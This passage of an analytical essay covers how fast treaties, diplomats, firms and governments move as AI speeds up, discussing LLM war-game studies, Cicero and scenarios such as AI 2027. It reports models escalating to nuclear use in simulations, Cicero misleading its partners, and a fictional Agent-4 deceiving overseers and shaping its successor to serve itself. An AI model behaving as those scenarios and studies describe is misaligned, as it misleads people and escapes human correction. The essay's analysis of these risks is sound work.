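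The talks were slow, but they did gain support. In September 2025, 42 member countries said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the shared draft, and by August 2026 the number had risen to 66, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign group. Russia was not persuaded, and told the September meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions.

### The steps of a treaty

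A government first gives its delegates a mandate, or set of instructions. When the delegates agree on a text, they usually accept it provisionally and send it home for approval. Signing the treaty then shows that a government intends to join, but in most cases the treaty binds a country only once it ratifies, often after a vote in parliament. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators voting must agree. The treaty takes effect when enough countries have ratified it.

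| Step | What takes the time | What AI could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Ministries study the question and settle their differences | The study |
| Negotiation | Bargaining, and waiting for the next session | Comparing drafts, translating, finding wording |
| Provisional agreement | Legal and language checks, approval from capitals | Most of the checks |
| Signature | Political timing | Very little |
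| Ratification | The parliamentary timetable, votes, changes to national law | Drafting the national laws |
| Taking effect | Other countries' ratifications, then a fixed wait | Nothing |

A new protocol on autonomous weapons would take effect six months after 20 countries had accepted it, so it could not take effect at machine speed even if every country agreed today.

Governments can agree on a treaty much faster if they leave out those that object. In October 1996 Canada invited countries that wanted to ban anti-personnel landmines to return to Ottawa and sign a treaty by December 1997, and 122 did. The treaty took effect in March 1999, but China, Russia and the United States have never joined. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons face the same choice between a quick treaty and one that includes the main producers.

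A treaty can also fail at home. President Clinton signed a ban on nuclear tests in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999. In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described negotiations between states as a two-level game, in which negotiators bargain with each other at one level and with their own parliaments, parties and interest groups at the other. He called all the deals that could win approval at home a "win-set". Two governments can reach a lasting deal only if their win-sets overlap.

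Suppose two countries are negotiating how many missiles each may keep. One parliament will ratify any limit up to 60, and the other will ratify any limit of 50 or more, so any limit from 50 to 60 would pass in both. A program given both figures would find this range at once. But if the first country's constitution requires a two-thirds majority, and that majority will accept at most 45, no limit would pass in both countries.

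A small win-set, meaning a narrow range of deals that would be accepted at home, can strengthen a negotiator's bargaining position, much as a tight limit can strengthen that of a company's AI agent. Løvold reports corridor talk that Russia was playing a two-level game in Geneva, because the head of its delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept any negotiations. A capital can send instructions within minutes, so if the report is right, Moscow probably chose not to send them.

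International bargaining can also change which policies are possible at home. Putnam's main example is the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, where West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise. Some people in each government already wanted the step their country took, and the foreign demand helped them win the argument. AI might help negotiators notice such trades sooner if it had good information about the factions in each government.

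### What AI does for diplomats

There is little published evidence on how much AI speeds up diplomacy. The US State Department gave its staff a chatbot, StateChat, in 2024, mainly for office work such as drafting, translating and summarising. The UN now transcribes meetings automatically, so a country with two diplomats in Geneva can search the transcripts of meetings they could not attend.

The transcript of the September meeting also shows why someone has to check it. It spells the chair's name in at least five ways, and it has "controlling human judgment", which could mean nearly the opposite of the requirement for "control and human judgement" that in den Bosch was almost certainly describing. An error like that would matter in talks where governments argued until dawn over the words "negotiate" and "elaborate".

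Small delegations probably have the most to gain from AI. The American and Russian delegations each had about ten legal experts in September, nearly double the number in many other delegations. During the 15 hours of revisions, a model could have helped a small delegation see what it was losing by comparing each new version with the last one, with existing law and with the delegation's instructions. The delegation could still have done no more than object, and under the consensus rule an objection would have blocked the whole report. Delegates would also need a system they trusted with confidential texts, which may rule out one run by a company in a rival country.

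Searching for compromise wording is a more ambitious use. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, has experimented with models that search past peace agreements and both sides' stated positions for possible terms to end the war in Ukraine. The Habermas Machine looked for wording that small groups of British citizens could agree on, but they had nothing at stake. No published trial seems to have tested whether such a tool helps governments reach an agreement sooner.

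### Cicero and the board game Diplomacy

The best-known early success of AI in negotiation is Cicero, a program Meta presented in November 2022 that plays the game Diplomacy. Seven players represent the European powers of the early twentieth century, make alliances in private conversation, and then reveal their moves at the same time. Cicero predicted what the other players would do, chose moves for itself and its intended partners, and used a language model to write messages proposing those moves. In 40 online games against people, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top tenth of those who had played more than once.

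Cicero's designers trained it to be largely honest with its partners, but other researchers later found games in which it misled them. Diplomacy also includes only the international one of Putnam's two levels, because a player who promises to leave Belgium alone does not need a parliament to approve the promise.

### Crisis simulations with language models

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five language models by having each one run all eight imaginary countries in a 14-day simulation. Each day the countries responded to one another by choosing from 27 kinds of action, from talks to a nuclear attack, and the researchers scored how violent the actions were. All five models escalated, often suddenly, though nuclear attacks were rare. GPT-3.5's score rose from about 10 to 26 even when the simulation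 started without a conflict.

Another 2024 experiment, by Max Lamparth and colleagues, was unusual because it compared models with national-security experts. In a simulated crisis between the United States and China, the models could be more aggressive than the experts. A 2025 CSIS benchmark tested several models on foreign-policy scenarios and showed that their advice differed widely and depended on which country they were advising.

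*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the highest rates of nuclear use. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both leaders announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and only once. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering.

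Deadlines seem to have made GPT-5.2 much more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons. It used them in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may have contributed.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much more restraint. They gave eight models 76 escalation scenarios, each with five possible answers, and asked every version of every question five times. The models chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of answers, but threatened to use them in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model. All five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the questions. For 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others.

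Part of the gap between the two studies is arithmetic. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If a model had a 2 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn, independently of the others, the chance that it would do so at least once in a game would be

1 − 0.98^16 = 0.28

or 28 per cent. The rest of the gap must come from the models and the set-up. Payne's leaders faced an opponent who hit back, in a game that always had a winner, so a concession looked like losing. Jensen and colleagues asked single questions that left out steps such as consulting allies, sending a private message or asking for more information.

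Real leaders have those options and use them. In 1962 Khrushchev withdrew his missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey. The simulations are therefore weak evidence of how often governments advised by AI would go to war. They are better evidence about the advice itself, which can change when an official asks the same question again, so an official who asks only once would not know that it varies.

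### Quicker agreement and quicker escalation

Starting a war requires far fewer people to agree than making a treaty does. A treaty needs the agreement of both sides, their parliaments and, in Geneva, 128 countries, while one government can order an attack alone. Removing the work time from both would therefore shorten the time needed to launch an attack by a larger share. According to the Washington Post, an Anthropic chatbot helped American forces find almost 1,000 targets during the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. To review them all, ten teams working around the clock would have had about 14 minutes for each target.

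Faster analysis can also make a crisis safer. A government that understands the other side's position sooner has more time to debate its answer, provided the other side waits. The July 1914 crisis and the 1963 Washington-Moscow hotline suggest that faster messages help mainly when neither side wants war. AI could translate messages quickly and help one side explain an accident before the other responds.

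Payne's games included accidents that the opponent could not tell from deliberate attacks. A government also could not easily prove that its own AI had made a mistake. All the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Those promises do not cover the analysis that leaders see before they decide.

Governments could agree on limits in advance, as stock exchanges do with trading pauses. The December 2025 draft included provisions for states to limit how long and where an autonomous weapon operates, what it can attack and how many times, and to make sure someone can switch it off. A required delay between a machine's recommendation and an attack would be harder to agree on. A ship under missile fire has seconds to respond, so the rule would have to exempt defensive weapons, and every government would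 then have a reason to call its weapons defensive.

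## How scenarios of advanced AI portray the speed of governments and firms

Some writers on advanced AI expect companies to run many times faster than the governments that supervise them, perhaps within a few years. Others expect both to change gradually over decades. Most of these texts describe systems nobody has seen, so the texts are weak evidence of how fast institutions will move. They are more useful for seeing which part of a decision each writer expects AI to shorten, and whether the writer gives a reason.

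The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025. According to Rodriguez and Cox, millions of people have read it, including US Vice President JD Vance. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents gradually take over its research. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues drew on comments from more than 100 readers and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play companies and governments.

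### Company and White House decisions in *AI 2027*

| Date | OpenBrain | The US government |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | Releases a cheaper version of its Agent-1 model | The Defense Department expands its contracts with OpenBrain, but procurement rules slow it down |
| January to February 2027 | Keeps its next model, Agent-2, from the public | The president rejects nationalisation and adds security terms to a contract, too late to stop China stealing Agent-2 |
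| May | Keeps Agent-3 in-house | Requires security clearances for staff within two months |
| July | Releases a small version of Agent-3 a week after outside testers receive it | The president ignores rival companies' pleas for rules that would slow OpenBrain |
| August | Agrees to an emergency shutdown system | Tightens chip export rules, wiretaps OpenBrain's staff and plans for seizing rivals' data centres |
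| September | The safety team asks to shelve Agent-4 | |
| October | Accepts a joint Oversight Committee | Congress issues subpoenas, and the committee votes on Agent-4 |

OpenBrain's speed in the scenario is based on explicit calculations. In March 2027 it runs enough copies of Agent-3 to equal 50,000 of the best human programmers, each working 30 times faster. Its research speeds up only fourfold, partly because experiments still need computer time. By Amdahl's law, research would speed up about fourfold if programming became nearly instant but a quarter of the original research time remained. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think about 50 times as fast as people, and the company makes a year's progress in algorithms every week.

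People at OpenBrain still make the large decisions, but they can no longer check the work they are deciding about. Staff need several days to verify one day of Agent-3's work. When researchers suggest ideas, they learn at once that the AIs tested and rejected them three weeks earlier. By autumn, the people inside the company resemble a board of directors that gets occasional updates from management.

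In *AI 2027*, the president decides within weeks, using tools that need few other people's consent. These are mainly contract terms, export rules, wiretaps and the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. No agency writes a regulation, and even the Oversight Committee is created by amending an existing contract, according to a note in the scenario. This part of the timeline is plausible because governments have often moved this fast when one office could decide. It would be much less plausible if any step had needed a new law.

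In October a whistleblower leaks a memo about signs that Agent-4 is working against the company. A committee of company leaders and officials then votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story splits into two endings.

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 then designs its successor to serve Agent-4, and the story ends in human extinction.

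In the slowdown ending, the vote goes 6–4 the other way, so two changed votes would be enough to switch endings. OpenBrain cuts the shared memory through which Agent-4's copies communicate, brings in several dozen outside researchers, catches the copies in contradictory lies and shuts the model down. In November the president uses the Defense Production Act to close five rivals' AI projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world total rises from 20 to 50 per cent.

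Mars took 484 days to buy one snack company, so a month to reach a deal with five rivals looks very short. In the scenario, the rivals' leaders accept in return for concessions, including a place in the project. Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that forcing them to accept would be a huge legal and political nightmare. The speed of this deal is probably the weakest assumption in their timeline.

*AI 2027* portrays bargaining between states as much slower. In December 2027 the United States and China consider a mutual slowdown, and engineers on both sides think they could verify it. The main obstacle is political, because neither government wants to be seen as giving in, and nothing comes of the talks. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a review published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls the race ending the only realistic path and says the slowdown ending relies on "wildly optimistic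 miracles".

### Companies whose managers are software

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's early 2025 essay on fully automated firms covers only companies. Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025) quotes his opening claim that people misjudge the future by imagining everyone with a clever assistant. Patel thinks the larger advantage is that AI workers are digital, so a company can copy them, merge what they have learned and run as many as it can afford.

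Patel imagines an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, with enough computing power to follow everything the company does. It could compare a thousand strategies in minutes, including how the Federal Trade Commission would react if Google bought eBay. Such a firm would have almost no queue time, because another copy could always read the file. It would probably also spend much less time bargaining, since copies of one manager have fewer conflicting interests than the heads of rival departments. The copies might still disagree, because Jensen and colleagues found that a single model often gave different answers to the same question about nuclear escalation.

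Patel's argument is convincing for decisions that stay inside the company. But a firm that could forecast the FTC's answer well would still have to wait for it, which can take nearly a year. Patel doesn't discuss how fast governments would respond to such firms. He also imagines software replacing the people who run a company, but company law in Delaware and Germany does not allow software to replace board members.

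In *Looking back from 2041*, a scenario on the Effective Altruism Forum, the first fully automated corporations appear in 2032 and are mostly gimmicks. Over the next few years AI takes over management in many companies, but they keep human boards, and some people keep jobs that suit them. This resembles the self-driving subsidiary that Armour and Eidenmüller described, in which people sit on the parent company's board and software runs the subsidiary.

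The economist Robin Hanson wrote *The Age of Em* in 2016, before language models could do much. His "ems" are computer emulations of particular human brains. Running an em faster costs more but is often worth it, so he expects a typical one to think about 1,000 times as fast as a person. The economy might double every month or so, and the era of ems might last a year or two in calendar time. Hanson expects bosses to run faster than their subordinates so that they can attend more meetings, which would reduce the wait for their attention.

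Hanson's scenario is unusual because bargaining speeds up along with the work. His ems are emulated human minds, with human loyalties and quarrels, so they need as much discussion as people do but get through it sooner. At 1,000 times human speed, a year of argument takes less than nine hours. Ordinary people, who mostly live off their investments, could not follow the ems' politics as it happened. The ems might accept their laws as legitimate, but people would have much less reason to.

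### Reasons to expect slow institutions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and the time organisations take to reorganise around those products. Factories needed about four decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to redesign the buildings, the layout and the jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. A hospital can learn how a system fails only by using it on real cases, which it can't safely do quickly.

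The factory example is good evidence about firms that people reorganise, but weaker evidence if AI can do the reorganising, since no factory owner in 1900 had a machine that could plan a new factory. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that real-world testing would still take time, though this would slow change more in hospitals and railways than in an advertising agency. They also treat regulation as one of the useful ways to slow change, so in their account institutions are slow partly by choice.

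The philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect technology to speed up far more than government. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to speed up research could produce a century of technological progress within a few years. Their summary adds that once AI meaningfully substitutes for human researchers, a century's progress in a decade is likely even if computing power stops growing. The new technologies would force governments to make one hard-to-reverse decision after another.

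To illustrate how quickly AI could bring about change, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the past century's events happening ten times faster. The 13 days of the Cuban missile crisis would shrink to 31 hours, and Kennedy's six days between seeing the photographs and announcing the blockade to about 14 hours. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI advisers could help, but that governments cannot leave every such problem for later AI systems, because some problems will arrive before the advisers are good enough.

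The comparison assumes the gap rather than proving it, because it speeds up events but not the people responding to them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes the same assumption in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a tree-like creature who needs a whole day to greet another of his kind. Unlike Treebeard, who is slow by nature, governments can pass a law within days in an emergency.

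In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition might speed up institutions whether or not anyone wants it to. They say firms and states serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can replace those people, a company that waits for human approval will tend to lose to one that doesn't, and a state may face the same pressure from its rivals. They describe no sudden event and give no date. Some institutions also face much less competition than others. A trading firm that waited for approval of each trade would lose money the same day, while a ministry that takes two years over a heating law usually has no competitor.

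| Text | Tempo of firms | Tempo of governments | Reason offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | A year's progress in algorithms each week by September 2027 | Weeks for the president, slower for Congress and treaties | AI does the research, and the president uses powers that need little consent |
| Patel's essay | Much faster than firms run by people | Not discussed | Companies can copy and merge digital workers |
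| MacAskill and Moorhouse | A century's technical progress in ten years or less | Much slower than technology | AI replaces researchers sooner than it replaces leaders |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Decades to reorganise | Slow, partly on purpose | Redesigning work and testing for safety take time |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Faster as people leave the process | Faster under pressure from rivals | Competition punishes waiting for people |
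| Hanson | About 1,000 times human speed | Also very fast | The people who decide are themselves fast emulations |

Narayanan and Kapoor argue from history that firms will move at a human pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse mostly assume, as Amodei does, that governments will too, and they focus on showing that technology will be fast. Patel and Hanson argue that firms would move at machine pace because of what digital minds could do. Hanson also portrays politics as fast, which follows from his assumption about who would take part.

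*AI 2027* gives arguments for how fast its company moves but mostly assumes how fast its government does. Its research supplements cover computing power, timelines, the pace of AI improvement and the goals AI systems might have, but none covers how long a president takes to decide. Its tabletop exercises offer some support for the government's speed, though they cannot reproduce the weeks a file waits for a meeting. *AI 2027* says the progress it depicts in 2027 could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster. At the slow end, that year's progress would take five years, in which an American agency could finish a hard regulation, going by GAO's average of four years.

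### What happened in 2025 and 2026

Companies have kept close to the *AI 2027* calendar. In the scenario, the newest Agent-1 can double the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress by January 2027. In November 2026, the evaluation group METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The two measures differ because the scenario counts only algorithms. OpenBrain also decides to keep its best model in-house. Similarly, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their strongest internal models can no longer be safely released.

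The forecasts about governments have been less accurate. The Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in mid-2025, more than a year before it expands its direct contracts in the scenario. In the scenario, China begins merging its AI research into one national project in mid-2026, but the country's leading AI companies have remained rivals.

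The scenario was also wrong about who would ask for rules. In the story, trailing companies demand regulation to slow the leader, but leading companies actually asked for limits on themselves. Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours. Seventeen days later, on 29 September, the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. The accord needed no vote and included no means of enforcement. Eleven weeks after Amodei's call, VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws.

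Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that AI companies were responsible for making AI safe, according to Saunders (2026) in *AIPolitics 29*. A letter on the New York State Assembly (2026) website asked the companies to negotiate a pacing agreement among themselves because AI was developing so quickly, but said this should not replace government action.

Diplomats, however, moved sooner than in Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, where Chinese approaches about an AI treaty lead nowhere in August 2027. By November 2026, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the White House had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Like the 1963 hotline, it would speed up messages but not settle the dispute.

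In July 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their median date for an AI that matches the best programmers a year and a half later. A November 2025 note explained that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level AI, while their median dates were somewhat later. The later dates give institutions more time to prepare but do not slow the months of rapid progress that follow.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, the sequel to *AI 2027*, has the United States and China agree on a verified slowdown so that superintelligence arrives only in 2040, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote both scenarios, said that development should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year, partly because governments would otherwise have too little time to work out policy, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reports. *Plan A* recommends this slowdown, whereas *AI 2027* endorsed neither of its endings.

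### Amodei's waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. His November essay proposes that American law set a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI. A company with a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to make future frontier models more capable. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

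The proposal would require a waiting period, like the comment period for a federal rule. Because the pause would be the default, people would not have to win an argument for it under pressure. In *AI 2027*, the safety team has to persuade a committee to stop using Agent-4 while a Chinese rival is two months behind. The required pause would cover only capabilities research, though, so Agent-4 could still have done safety research and guarded the company's network, two jobs that gave it many opportunities to deceive people.

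A wait of 75 days would delay a company by less than 75 days, because it could continue its research with the previous model. If research moves at m times the human pace with the old model and n times with the new one, a wait of W days costs about

W × (1 − m/n) days

In *AI 2027*, the last version of Agent-1 doubles the pace of OpenBrain's research and Agent-2 triples it. If OpenBrain kept using Agent-1 while people tested Agent-2 for 75 days, the wait would set OpenBrain back 25 days. Agent-4 speeds research up 50 times, compared with 25 times for the models before it, so the same wait would set OpenBrain back about 38 days.

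In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) also estimates a modest effect, using a much fuller model. He estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These are medians of wide ranges, and he generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Lifland supports the wait but wants a longer one and an international agreement, because he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many more years than the American lead over China allows.

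Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Lifland calculates that this would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer grossly inadequate. Even on his optimistic assumption that AI needs six more generations of Claude to become dangerously capable, the waits would total at most 84 days. Anthropic also put off training its next model from November to January. Amodei said the delay had let the company move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security problems, which is some evidence that a short delay can be useful even when it hardly postpones the technology.

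David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture." He argues that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of regulation, especially if they sell a single family of models, while the many small companies that adapt models for business customers cannot. This is a serious objection to the plan's compulsory risk assessments, outside tests and resident evaluators if they apply to small models. It is a weaker objection to the wait, which applies only to much stronger frontier models. If anything, the wait would hurt the leading company most and give its rivals a chance to catch up.

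Sacks had answered Amodei's September call by telling him that the leading companies could slow down without anyone's permission. A company can do this at once, as Anthropic's 14 days show, but Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and the difference suggests how little a company will give up while its competitors continue. Amodei therefore wants a law that binds them all. Such a law would not bind Chinese companies, so an American government that felt it was losing the race might look for a way around it. The obvious way would be a national security exemption, much like the "good cause" exemption for federal rules.
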